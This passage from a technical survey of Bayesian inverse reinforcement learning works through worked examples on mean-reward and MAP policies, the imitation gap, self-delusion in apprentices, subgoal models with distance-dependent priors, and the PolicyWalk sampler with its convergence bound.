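If an apprentice will start in one state and wants a high expected return, the sum is the relevant measure and the theorem holds. Ramachandran and Amir also used the 1-norm in their experiments. But Šošić and colleagues score policies by the 2-norm of the losses divided by the 2-norm of the optimal values, and the theorem does not guarantee that the mean-reward policy is best under that measure.

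The mean-reward policy also requires rewards that are comparable across hypotheses. Suppose the observer multiplies every reward under H1 by ten and assumes β = 0.1 under that hypothesis instead of 1. The predicted action probabilities stay the same, so no demonstration can distinguish the two versions of H1. But the average Q-values at the junction change from 4, 6 and 7 to 40, 6 and 32.2, and the mean-reward policy now goes Left. The MAP policy still goes Right, because it uses only the action probabilities. An observer who is unsure of β therefore needs a prior that sets the scale of the rewards under each hypothesis in order to use the mean-reward policy.

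### When the mean-reward policy contradicts the expert

Choi and Kim support their objection to the posterior mean with an example that has five states in a chain, s1 to s5 from left to right, and γ = 0.9. Action a1 moves the expert one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one to the left with probability 0.4. Action a2 always leads to s1. The true rewards are 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 in the other states, which makes a1 the best action everywhere. The observer has seen the expert take a1 in every state and knows that the three middle rewards are 0, but must infer the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. Their priors are Gaussian with variance 1, centred on the true values.

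The optimal policy for the MAP reward takes a1 in every state, as the expert does, but the mean-reward policy takes a2 in s1. With a uniform prior, the MAP policy still matches the expert's, but the mean-reward policy takes a2 in s2 as well. If a blocked step at either end leaves the agent in place, an apprentice who starts in s1 and stays there collects a discounted reward of 1, while one who copies the expert can expect 2.14.

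Under the same assumption about the ends, a1 is the best action in s1 only if the reward in s5 is at least 3.88 times the reward in s1. Only 13 per cent of the possible pairs of rewards satisfy this condition. If the observer had assumed that the expert never makes mistakes, the other 87 per cent would have had zero probability. The mean would then have satisfied the condition, because a policy that is optimal under several reward functions is also optimal under any average of them. In the example, the expert's choice of a1 is not optimal under the mean because the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, so a few demonstrations leave much of the probability on rewards for which a1 was a mistake.

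The Gaussian prior also gives the MAP reward an advantage, because the prior's peak is at the true rewards, 0.1 and 1. Its means are about 0.47 and 0.54, because the rewards have to lie between 0 and 1 and the prior is nearly flat in that range. Choi and Kim's statement that the prior mean equals the true reward holds only without that restriction. The MAP reward also does well with the uniform prior, so the Gaussian prior's peak doesn't fully explain its performance.

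The example shows that a mean-reward apprentice may not copy an action it has seen the expert take. This is an error if the goal is to do what the expert does, but an apprentice that aims to maximise expected reward has to consider that the expert may have made a mistake, and how much reward copying it would lose. In the chain, staying in s1 would be worth 10 if the reward there were 1. An apprentice that thinks this reasonably likely has reason to stay, although staying turns out badly under the true rewards. Anyone who trusts the expert more than this can raise β, which moves the mean towards rewards that agree with the demonstrations.

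The MAP policy can contradict a demonstration as well, though seeing an action never makes it less probable in the same state. Write p for the probability of the action under a given reward function and E for the average over the posterior. Before the demonstration, the predicted probability is E[p]. Afterwards, Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each reward function by p/E[p], so the predicted probability becomes

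E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p].

Because a variance cannot be negative, seeing an action raises its predicted probability unless every plausible reward function gives that action the same probability. If the person at the junction goes Left, the predicted probability of Left rises from 0.381 to 0.953 and the MAP policy switches from Right to Left. If the person goes Middle, the posterior does not change and the MAP policy still chooses Right.

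### When the expert knows more

Even a perfect prediction of the expert's action can be a poor guide for the apprentice if the expert knows something the apprentice does not. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns to pick fruit from human demonstrations. People reach for a fruit that looks ripe and leave it on the branch if it feels hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should turn a doubtful fruit round and inspect it from all sides. The demonstrations never show this because people can judge ripeness by feel.

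The main example is a version of a classic problem with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and gold is behind the other. An agent can open either door or listen for the tiger first. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door, and −1 for listening. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the other door. Over many demonstrations, the tiger is behind each door half the time, so the expert opens each door half the time and never listens. An apprentice who does not know where the tiger is will therefore predict a probability of 0.5 for opening each door and 0 for listening.

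This prediction is correct, but an apprentice who follows it does badly. Opening either door without listening has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, an apprentice who listens first and then opens the other door gets 10 − 1 = 9, ignoring discounting. The MAP policy never listens, because listening has a predicted probability of zero. More demonstrations would only make the apprentice surer that the expert never listens.

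The same missing information can also distort the inferred rewards. In one experiment by Vuorio and colleagues, the expert wanted to reach a rewarding state and preferred a route that avoided a penalty, but that route was not always available, and only the expert could see whether it was. One of these two situations occurred nine times in ten. A learner that ignored the hidden difference had to explain the expert's detours through the penalised state as a preference, so it inferred rewards that led to worse policies. A learner that inferred the situation along with the reward performed as well as a policy trained on the true rewards.

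The solution has three steps. The apprentice first infers a posterior over rewards, allowing for the facts that only the expert knew. The demonstrations contain no evidence about the reward for exploring by listening, so the apprentice then adds a prior that sets the reward for a listening state at k times the highest possible reward. Finally, it computes a policy that depends on everything it has observed so far, so that it can listen first and choose a door later.

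As the average k in the prior rises towards 1, the apprentice listens more often and finds the gold more reliably. But at k = 1 it never opens a door, because listening is as rewarding as gold. In a larger maze, a range of intermediate values produced about the same behaviour as hand-written rewards. Someone has to supply this prior, and Vuorio and colleagues also assume that the apprentice knows in advance which states it can safely explore.

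The final step uses only the mean of the posterior over rewards. The apprentice never observes a reward, so it cannot learn anything that would make the spread of the posterior matter. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem holds for the same reason. The apprentice can, however, reduce its uncertainty about the tiger's position by listening. If it averaged over the two positions and planned as if it could learn nothing more, it would have no reason to listen.

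### The apprentice's own actions are not evidence

An apprentice that acts repeatedly can also mislead itself by treating its own actions as demonstrations. Suppose it draws its action at the junction at random from the averaged prediction and happens to go Left. If it adds this action to the demonstrations D, it becomes almost certain of H1 and will nearly always go Left from then on, even though its random choice is no evidence of the person's preferences.

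Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this a self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. They illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so an observer who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is in it. An apprentice who picks box 1 by sampling from its prediction of the expert's action, and then reasons the same way about its own choice, becomes certain, before looking, that the box contains the prize, although the chance is one half.

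The remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions, meaning actions whose cause lies outside the model of the expert. Write θ for the unknown, which may be the position of the prize or the expert's reward function, and o for what the apprentice observes after taking action a. The two ways of updating are

- as if the expert had acted: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)
- as an intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a).

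The second leaves out the probability that the expert would have taken the action. What happened afterwards still counts as evidence.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an apprentice pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is the best falls from 0.2 to 0.08. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 0.33, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it is not. Each further losing pull of arm 3 that the apprentice treats as the expert's doubles the odds of arm 3 against each of the other arms.

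The apprentice made this mistake in three runs of twenty rounds. It settled on the best arm, arm 1, in only one of them. In the other two, it settled on arm 3 and mostly on arm 2, respectively. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and moved towards arm 1 in all three runs.

A Bayesian apprentice with an explicit posterior over rewards can avoid the problem by putting only the expert's actions into D. A sequence model has a harder time avoiding it, because it is trained to continue a record of actions and observations and treats every entry alike. Ortega and colleagues show that such a model can learn the distinction if the expert reveals, at each step of training, what they would have done in the model's place. They describe learning it from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. The mistake does little harm when the observations already reveal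 most of what the expert knows.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) distinguishes self-delusion from a second failure in agents of this kind, predictor-policy incoherence. This second failure can arise when an apprentice uses the model to predict which actions usually lead to success, and the record contains a few excellent players among many poor ones. For instance, a chess sacrifice that wins with perfect play may have lost in most recorded games because most of the players who tried it could not follow it up. The model then correctly predicts a loss after the sacrifice, so the apprentice avoids a move that the best policy would make.

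### Drawing one hypothesis at a time

Drawing an action from the averaged prediction is equivalent to drawing a reward function from the posterior and then an action from the expert model for that reward function. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is Thompson sampling, a method of exploration that dates from 1933. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses a version for tasks with repeated episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an MDP from its posterior, computes the optimal policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends. The agent thus uses each policy with the probability that it is optimal.

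Keeping to one hypothesis for a whole episode avoids the incoherence of the MAP policy. In the ring road example, the apprentice draws one of the three homes and drives to it, so it always leaves the ring road at some exit.

Osband and colleagues prove that the agent's expected regret, its total shortfall compared with the optimal policy, grows no faster than τS√(AT), up to a logarithmic factor, where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps so far. Because this bound grows with the square root of T, the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. But the agent in their analysis observes the reward at every step, which an apprentice in inverse reinforcement learning usually cannot do.

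At the junction, an apprentice that draws a hypothesis and takes the best action under it goes Left with probability 0.4 and Right with probability 0.6. Its expected value is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2, less than the certain 7 from going Middle. If it can see the reward, it learns from the first trip which path the person prefers and gets 10 on the second. Its expected total is then 15.2, compared with 14 for going Middle twice. If it cannot see the reward, the second trip is worth 5.2 again and the total is 10.4.

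## A model built for prediction: experts who pursue subgoals

The examples so far have three candidate reward functions each, few enough to average over by hand. A grid of 400 squares, each with or without a reward, has 2^400 candidates, more than 10^120. Šošić and colleagues keep the average manageable by considering only reward functions that reward a single state. An expert with one such goal can do little more than walk to it, so in their model the expert pursues different subgoals in different parts of the state space or at different times.

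### One reward at one goal state

They took the idea from Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012). A subgoal is a state g, and its reward function is

R_g(s) = C if s = g, and 0 otherwise,

where C is a positive constant. For each action, the expert picks a subgoal and then chooses as a Boltzmann-rational expert with reward function R_g would.

Switching subgoals explains behaviour that a single reward function cannot. A person might leave home, run three errands and go home again. If home is worth returning to, a reward function that depends only on location gives the person no reason to leave. Michini and How simulated such a round trip on a 20 × 20 grid, with four subgoals, the last of which was the starting square. Their method found all four subgoals, while three methods that fit a single reward function never converged on a policy that matched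 the demonstrations.

Having one rewarded state per hypothesis also limits the amount of planning. With |S| states there are at most |S| reward functions, so the observer solves at most |S| planning problems and stores the Q-values. The observer can then consider any number of combinations of subgoals without planning again. Michini and How shortened the list of reward functions further by allowing only states that the expert visited as subgoals. This assumes that the expert reached every subgoal during the demonstration, which is false if the recording stopped early.

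Šošić and colleagues state, without a full proof, that subgoals can reproduce any policy that is optimal for some reward function, if necessary by giving every state its own subgoal. This is true if every action has a certain outcome, because the state an action leads to can serve as its subgoal, but it can fail if outcomes are uncertain. Suppose action M leads to g1 or g2 with probability 0.5 each, and the expert can stay in either state for good. Action A leads to g1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the expert in place, and action B does the same for g2. If the expert values g1 and g2 equally, with a reward of 1 per step in either state and γ = 0.9, M is the best action because it is worth 9, compared with 8.73 for A or B. But A is better if only g1 matters, B is better if only g2 matters, and both are better than M if the aim is to stay put. So M, like Middle at the junction,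 is a good compromise but not the best action for any single goal.

### Why counting subgoals is not enough

Michini and How use a Chinese restaurant process as the prior for assigning demonstrations to subgoals, so they do not have to fix the number of subgoals in advance. If n_j of the n demonstrations so far belong to subgoal j, the next one belongs to it with probability n_j/(n + η) and to a new subgoal with probability η/(n + η). A larger η makes new subgoals more likely.

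This prior causes trouble when the observer wants a prediction for a new state. Suppose the observer has already worked out all the subgoals and knows which demonstrations belong to each. Leaving aside the small chance of a new subgoal, the prediction is

p(a | s, D) = Σ p(a | s, g_j) × n_j / n,

where the sum runs over the subgoals. The state s affects how the expert would pursue each subgoal, but not which subgoal the expert is likely to have there. As Šošić and colleagues point out, the weights depend only on how often the expert used each subgoal, so they are the same everywhere.

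For example, the corridor could have six cells, with possible subgoals in cells 1 and 6. The person went left from cells 2 and 3 and right from cell 5, and we assume they press the button towards the current subgoal with probability 0.8. If the first two demonstrations belong to the subgoal in cell 1 and the third to the one in cell 6, the predicted probability of going left is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6 in every cell from 2 to 5, including cell 5, where the person went right.

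For a new state, Michini and How suggest first choosing the most probable subgoal by summing over the actions the expert might take. But each subgoal's action probabilities add up to one, so the sum leaves only the subgoals' frequencies, and the rule picks the most common subgoal in every state. Their experiments could not reveal this problem because they compared the learned policy with the expert's only on the demonstrated state-action pairs, which already have subgoals.

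They also suggest following the subgoals as waypoints, in the order the expert reached them. This is reasonable for one recorded trip, but it does not work for state-action pairs without times, and it is hard to apply to several trips that pass through different subgoals.

### Linking nearby states

The fix is a prior under which nearby states tend to share a subgoal. Each state links either to itself or to one other state, usually a nearby one. States connected by a chain of links form a cluster and share one subgoal. An expert's action in one state is therefore evidence about the expert's subgoal in nearby states.

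Blei and Frazier (2009), in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*, introduced this prior for data such as news articles, which tend to resemble others from the same week. In the restaurant picture, customers choose other customers to sit with instead of choosing tables. Write c_i for the state to which state i links and Δ_ij for the distance from i to j. Then

p(c_i = j) ∝ ν if j = i, and f(Δ_ij) otherwise,

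where f is a function that does not increase with distance. A larger ν makes states link to themselves more often and so produces more clusters.

In the six-cell corridor with f(Δ) = exp(−Δ) and ν = 0.5, cell 4 links to cell 3 or cell 5 with probability 0.24 each, to itself with probability 0.32, and to cell 1 with probability 0.03. The ordinary Chinese restaurant process is the special case where f has the same value for all earlier items and is zero for later ones, so each new item joins a cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size.

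Distance is easy to define in a corridor but harder in an MDP whose states are positions in a board game. Šošić and colleagues define Δ_ij as the expected number of steps from i to j under the best policy for reaching j. The observer has already computed these policies while solving the planning problems. The distance from i to j may differ from the distance back, as it does on a one-way street. Šošić and colleagues also add a small constant to f so that even distant states have some chance of being linked, which lets an expert approach the same subgoal from two separate regions.

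Unlike the ordinary process, this prior is sensitive to items with no data. Blei and Frazier give the example of a disease that may spread between two cities. Discovering a third city between them should change the probability that it spreads, even if nobody knows whether the third city has the disease. In a grid world, dividing the same floor into smaller squares can therefore change the predictions even if the demonstrations stay the same.

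*A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl, 2016) had already used the prior in a model without goals, to group states in which an expert acts alike. The paper explains that the observed actions alone cannot form sensible regions, because two groups of states often have some actions in common. An action seen in one state may therefore not show which group the state belongs to, so the model also has to use the state's location.

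### From links to a predicted action

Write c for a complete set of links, one for each state. The observer first supposes that c is known and considers only the cluster that contains the new state s. The posterior probability of a goal g for that cluster is

p(g | D, c) = p(g) × Π p(a_d | s_d, g) / Z,

where the product runs over the demonstrations inside the cluster and Z makes the probabilities of the candidate goals add up to one. Demonstrations in other clusters have no effect, because they concern other subgoals.

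The second step averages over the goals:

p(a | s, D, c) = Σ p(a | s, g) × p(g | D, c).

If the cluster contains no demonstrations, the posterior over its goal is simply the prior, and the prediction is correspondingly vague.

The third step averages over the links, which the observer does not actually know:

p(a | s, D) = Σ p(a | s, D, c) × p(c | D).

This is again the posterior predictive action distribution, but a hypothesis now consists of a set of links and a goal for each cluster, instead of one reward function for the whole state space. The sum over goals has at most |S| terms, but the sum over sets of links has |S|^|S| terms, because each state can link to any state. For 400 states, that number has 1,041 digits.

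The observer therefore draws N sets of links from p(c | D) and takes the plain average of their predictions. Šošić and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which starts from arbitrary links and then revisits the states one at a time. At each state it removes the link and draws a new one while the other links stay in place. A link that leaves the clusters unchanged keeps its prior weight, ν or f(Δ_ij). If the link would merge two clusters A and B, the sampler multiplies this weight by

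L(A and B together) / (L(A) × L(B)),

where L is the probability of all the actions demonstrated in a cluster if they share one unknown subgoal, L = Σ p(g) × Π p(a_d | s_d, g). The ratio is above one if a common subgoal explains the actions better than two separate ones.

Suppose cells 1 to 3 of the corridor form the left cluster, cells 5 and 6 form the right one, and the two goals are equally probable beforehand. The left cluster contains two presses of the left button, so L = 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. The right cluster contains one press of the right button, so L = 0.5. For all three presses together, L = 0.5 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.08. The ratio is 0.08 / (0.34 × 0.5) = 0.47, so the evidence against a merger is weak. With ten presses of the left button in one cluster and ten of the right button in the other, the ratio would be about four in a million.

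In the left cluster, the posterior probability that the goal is cell 1 is 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94, and the predicted probability of going left is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76. In the right cluster, the goal is cell 6 with probability 0.8, and the predicted probability of going left is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The observer has no demonstration from cell 4. If cell 4 belongs to the right cluster in three-quarters of the Gibbs samples and to the left cluster in the rest, the predicted probability of going left is 0.75 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.43. The table compares these predictions with those based on subgoal frequencies.

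| Cell | Demonstrated action | Probability of left, from frequencies | Probability of left, from links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Left | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 4 | None | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Right | 0.60 | 0.32 |

An observer who used only the most probable clusters and the most probable goal for each would assign probability 0.8 to the expert moving right in cell 4. The averaged prediction is 0.57, because cell 4 may belong with the cells to its left and there is little evidence about the right cluster's goal. The MAP policy moves right in either case.

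The sampler works only with links and sums over the goals, so the observer never has to choose a reward function. An observer who wants to know the expert's goals can still compute the posterior over each cluster's goal afterwards.

### The cost of the calculation

Most of the planning happens before the sampling starts. With value iteration, a standard planning method, one sweep takes on the order of |S|² × |A| operations for each goal, where |A| is the number of actions. For a grid of 400 squares with eight actions, this is 1.28 million operations per goal and 512 million for all 400 goals. The calculations for each goal are independent, so several processors can share the work.

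A full pass of the sampler then takes on the order of G × n × K × M operations, for G candidate goals, n demonstrations, K clusters and M links. The spatial model has one link for every state. With 400 goals, 100 demonstrations, three clusters and 400 links, a pass takes about 48 million operations. If every demonstration formed its own cluster, K would equal n and the number of operations would grow with the square of the number of demonstrations.

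Michini and How reported run times for their earlier subgoal model, which also plans in advance. It needed 15.3 seconds to prepare and 0.21 seconds per iteration. Their implementation of Ramachandran and Amir's method needed 0.56 seconds to prepare and 3.27 seconds per iteration, because each iteration required a new plan. After five iterations, the subgoal model had the lower total time. The programs were not optimised, and an iteration does not achieve the same amount in each method, so these figures show only how each method's time is split between preparation and iterations.

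A model with richer rewards has to keep planning while it samples. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a Chinese restaurant process to group whole trajectories by the expert's reward function, which is a weighted sum of 16 features. Each evaluation of a reward function takes 100 rounds of value iteration. On a grid of 100 states, 500 passes over 20 trajectories took 134 seconds. The method separated two types of simulated expert perfectly, but it made many errors with three types whose behaviour overlapped. Unlike the subgoal models, it cannot split a single trajectory into stages with different goals.

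### Rescaling the Q-values

The corridor example assumed that the person presses the correct button with probability 0.8 in every cell. The Boltzmann model does not imply this, because its action probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards. Raising the reward of the right cell in the three-cell corridor from 1 to 10, with β fixed at 1, leaves the task and the best policy unchanged but reduces the chance of a mistake in the middle cell from 0.15 to about four in a hundred million.

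Discounting causes a related problem when the observer wants to locate a goal. In a long corridor with γ = 0.9, the Boltzmann model gives a step towards a cell with a reward of 1 a probability of 0.85 if the cell is one step away, but only 0.66 if it is ten steps away. The probability falls because discounting shrinks all the differences between Q-values. An observer who sees the step therefore favours the nearer goal, though the person would take the same step towards either.

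Šošić and colleagues found this effect and a second one on a grid with noisy moves. After an agent walked straight up the grid, the Boltzmann model gave high probability to goals near the end of the path, at the upper edge and in the corners. An agent whose goal is at an edge lands on it more often because it bounces off the wall. This raises the Q-values and makes the advantage of the demonstrated actions look larger.

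Their remedy is to rescale the Q-values in each state so that the best action has the value 1 and the worst has the value 0:

Q•(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q(s, b)) / (max Q(s, b) − min Q(s, b)),

where the minimum and maximum are over all actions b in the state. If all the actions are equally good, every Q• gets the same arbitrary value. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(β Q•(s, a)). In every state, the best action is exp(β) times as likely as the worst, whatever the reward. In the corridor, where there are only two buttons, β = ln 4 = 1.39 gives the correct one a probability of 0.8.

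Proposition 1 of the paper states that Q• stays the same if the observer replaces the reward function R with xR + y, for any positive x and any y. This holds because the Q-values become xQ + y/(1 − γ), so the constant cancels in both differences and x then cancels in the fraction. On the grid, the rescaled model spread probability more evenly along the continuation of the path and assigned less to the corners.

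The rescaling also discards information about how serious a mistake is, so the rescaled expert is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. The probabilities depend on the worst available action as well. Suppose one button leads to the goal in five steps and another in six. With β = ln 4 and no other buttons, the expert takes the shorter route four times as often as the longer one. If a third button leads to a dead end, the rescaled values are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the expert looks nearly indifferent between the two routes, taking the shorter one only 1.15 times as often.

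### Intentions that change over time

In the model described so far, each state has one subgoal. This suits an expert with fixed intentions, but not a person who crosses a square once on the way to the shop and again on the way home. For such cases, Šošić and colleagues link demonstrations to each other instead of linking states. The distance between two demonstrations is the time between them, so the expert tends to keep a subgoal for a while and then switch. Two demonstrations from the same state can have different subgoals. The prediction formula stays the same, except that the observer must specify a time as well as a state.

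An expert's behaviour can seem to change over time even when the expert's intentions do not. Suppose an expert goes to the shop only when the fridge is empty, but the observer's states include the expert's location and not whether the fridge is empty. The expert will then appear to change goals at random. If the observer knows the missing fact, they can add it to the state and use the spatial model. Otherwise, they can use the temporal model.

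Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, track a drone or a walking robot that may change its destination at any moment. They start with a fixed list of possible goals and a table of probabilities for switching between them. After each observed movement, they update the probability of every goal and predict the next position by averaging over the goals. The method runs about 547 times per second, which is fast enough for a moving robot.

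Yin and colleagues' expert model scores a move by how much it lengthens the shortest route to the goal. A step towards the goal adds nothing, and a step away in a corridor adds two steps, whether the goal is one cell away or ten. This avoids the bias towards near goals without any rescaling. They also infer the rationality coefficient from the movements instead of fixing it in advance. But for forecasts several steps ahead, they use a single estimate of the coefficient for each goal, so they average over goals but not over how reliably the target pursues them.

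Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, allow richer rewards but do not compute a posterior over them. They argue that Bayesian methods that leave the number of intentions open scale poorly. Their method fits a chosen number of reward functions as point estimates, and a small neural network uses the trajectory to assign each one a probability at every step. Switching can therefore depend on a long history, such as how often an animal has already met an obstacle.

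They tested the method on ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. With three reward functions, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring, it reached a log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out trajectories, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that also models history. The network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so these scores measure how well the model fits complete trajectories, not how well it predicts the next action. Like the models of Šošić and colleagues, this one needs a finite list of states.

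### Experiments with the subgoal models

Šošić and colleagues first applied their models to data from Michini and How's 20 × 20 grid, in which an agent walks round a wall in three stages. Both the spatial and the temporal version divided the path into smoother segments than the earlier model. For the stage in which the agent rounds the wall from the right, the posterior over the goal covered a wide area behind the wall, because the path is consistent with any goal there. The clusters come from a single sample near the peak of the posterior, so they do not show what averaging over the links adds.

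The main test of prediction used randomly generated MDPs with 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9. In each MDP, a chosen number of states had rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rest had zero reward. The expert took the best action 90 per cent of the time and a random worse one otherwise. The methods received only the states, not the actions, from ten-step trajectories. The subgoal sampler filled in each action based on how well it explained the next state and fitted the cluster's other actions.

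Šošić and colleagues compared the spatial model with five other methods over 100 runs, measuring how much value each method's policy lost relative to the optimal policy. Two of the five, maximum-margin and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, fit one reward function to all the data. The third is the goal-free Bayesian model of Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl, which averages over possible action probabilities in each cluster. The last two are Michini and How's model and an extension of it that first infers the subgoals, then gives each state the subgoal of the nearest demonstration.

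When few states had rewards, the subgoal methods did much better than the other three, even with very few demonstrations. As more states received rewards, Michini and How's model and its extension did much worse, but the spatial model still did better than all the other methods. This result is stronger than the one with few rewards, because an expert with many rewarded states does not fit the assumption of one goal at a time. The gap between the spatial model and the extension suggests that it helps to use the distances between states while inferring the subgoals, not only afterwards.

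The test does not show how much of the success comes from averaging. The two methods with a single reward function use a point estimate, but they also differ from the spatial model in the rewards they allow. The goal-free model does average, but without goals it cannot apply what it learns to distant states, so its heavy losses with little data are evidence for goals, not against averaging. None of the five rivals isolates the effect of averaging. That would require a model with the same subgoals, links and rescaled likelihood that predicts from the single most probable set of links and goals instead of the full average.

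Šošić and colleagues also used data from a KUKA robot arm that a person guided by hand. They reduced its movements to positions on a plane and eight directions. One task was to pass a series of markers and return to the start. The spatial model used four recordings, on a grid of 432 squares each two centimetres wide, to learn a policy that follows the cycle. The MAP policy also gives a direction for the squares in the middle of the cycle, where the arm never went. The predictive distribution was most spread out there, so the user can see that the direction is little more than a guess.

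Šošić and colleagues then tested the temporal model on eight recorded tasks, some with paths that cross themselves many times. A person marked where each stage ended, and the error was the distance from this point to the inferred subgoal. In most tasks, the typical error was about one centimetre, the width of a grid square. On average, the error was more than 70 per cent lower than that of Michini and How's model. The two models differ in both the prior and the likelihood, so the comparison does not show which change mattered more. It also gives little evidence about averaged predictions, because they scored the most probable location of each subgoal, using the whole recording.

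The last experiment returned to the random MDPs and let the learner choose the states in which the expert would demonstrate an action. The learner started with one demonstration from a random state. In 200 runs, it learned faster when it chose the states with the most uncertain predictions than when it chose states at random, under each of three measures of uncertainty. The spread of the predictive distribution is therefore a useful guide to what the model has yet to learn. The experiment did not test whether it is a better guide than the spread of a plug-in prediction.

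## Computing the posterior for general reward functions

The subgoal sampler plans only once for each possible goal, because each goal rewards a single state. If any state can have any reward, there are too many reward functions to plan for each one, so the observer must average over them without doing so. The methods for this differ in the size of problem they can handle and in how fully they average over the reward functions.

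### Listing every candidate

When the observer can list every candidate reward function, it can compute the average exactly. It solves one planning problem per candidate, then applies Bayes' theorem and the averaging formula. The planning does not depend on the demonstrations, so each new demonstration requires only one more multiplication per candidate.

If each cell in the three-cell corridor has a reward of either 0 or 1, there are eight reward functions, which we treat as equally likely. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the predicted probability that the person presses right in the left cell is 0.51 before any demonstration. It rises to 0.56 after the observer sees the person press right once in the middle cell, and to 0.66 after five such presses. It could not rise much further, because even a person who cares only about the right cell presses right in the left cell with probability 0.69.

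Each additional cell doubles the number of planning problems, so a 20-cell corridor requires more than a million. With eleven possible reward levels instead of two, ten cells require 26 billion. Enumeration therefore suits problems where we can use domain knowledge to list a few candidate reward functions, such as predicting the route of a driver who has a few plausible destinations.

### PolicyWalk

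For longer lists, the observer can sample reward functions from the posterior. PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It moves through the space of reward functions and spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. It places a grid with spacing δ over the space and proceeds as follows.

1. Pick a random grid point R and find its optimal policy by policy iteration, a planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
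2. Pick a neighbouring grid point R′ at random and compute the Q-values of the current policy under R′.
3. If some action now beats the one the policy takes, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy.
4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, p(R′ | D) / p(R | D)). Otherwise stay at R. Return to step 2.

Step 2 takes little computation because the Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards. Step 3 usually takes only a few rounds, since a small change in the rewards rarely changes the policy much. Step 4 uses only a ratio of posterior probabilities, so the observer never has to compute p(D).

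To predict the expert's action, an observer averages the action probabilities over the sampled reward functions. If the samples are independent, the observer doesn't need many. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across the posterior is at most 0.5, and the average of 1,000 such samples has a standard error of at most 0.016.

However, successive points of a random walk are far from independent. If the posterior has several peaks separated by improbable reward functions, the walk may stay near one peak for a long time. At the junction, a sampler that stayed near H1 would give Left a probability of 0.953, the same as the MAP plug-in. Comparing several walks started from different places can reveal this problem, but only if at least one of them finds the other peak.

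### The convergence theorem

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk needs only on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps to come within an error of ε of the posterior, where N is the number of states. The theorem assumes a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, and the bound on the number of steps results mostly from the requirement that Rmax be of order 1/N.

The proof uses a general result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on a cube. In the present notation, the number of steps is of order

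N² × Rmax² × L² × exp(2b) × log(1/ε),

where L measures how steeply the log posterior can change and b how far it can depart from a concave function, one with a single broad hill. With k demonstrations, L is of order βk/(1 − γ) and b is 2βk Rmax/(1 − γ). The proof puts N in place of k, so it covers at most about one demonstration per state. If Rmax is 1/N, then b does not grow with N, and the remaining factors multiply to N².

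Even then, the constant factor exp(2b) is enormous. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, b is 20 and the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Rewards this small also mean that the demonstrations carry almost no information about the expert. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values of two actions in the same state can differ by at most 18 × Rmax, or 18/N. In a problem with 1,000 states and two actions, an expert with β = 1 takes the better action with a probability of at most 0.5045. Even if two hypotheses disagree as strongly as this limit allows in every state, a thousand demonstrations would typically favour the true one by a factor of only about 1.2. With 100 states and 100 demonstrations, the factor is about 5. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling from a posterior that becomes nearly flat as the problem grows.

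Ramachandran and Amir write that the condition "is not really a restriction", because one can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing their mean without changing the optimal policy. This holds for a given reward function, but shrinking the rewards also changes the shape of the posterior unless the observer raises β by the same factor. Raising β in this way makes b grow with N, and the bound becomes exponential. For ten states, ten demonstrations, β = 1 and rewards of up to 1, exp(2b) is about 10¹⁷⁴. This is an upper bound, so PolicyWalk may still be fast in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

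*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) raises a different objection: the bound does not apply to infinite state spaces, and it soon becomes too loose to be useful for finite approximations of them.

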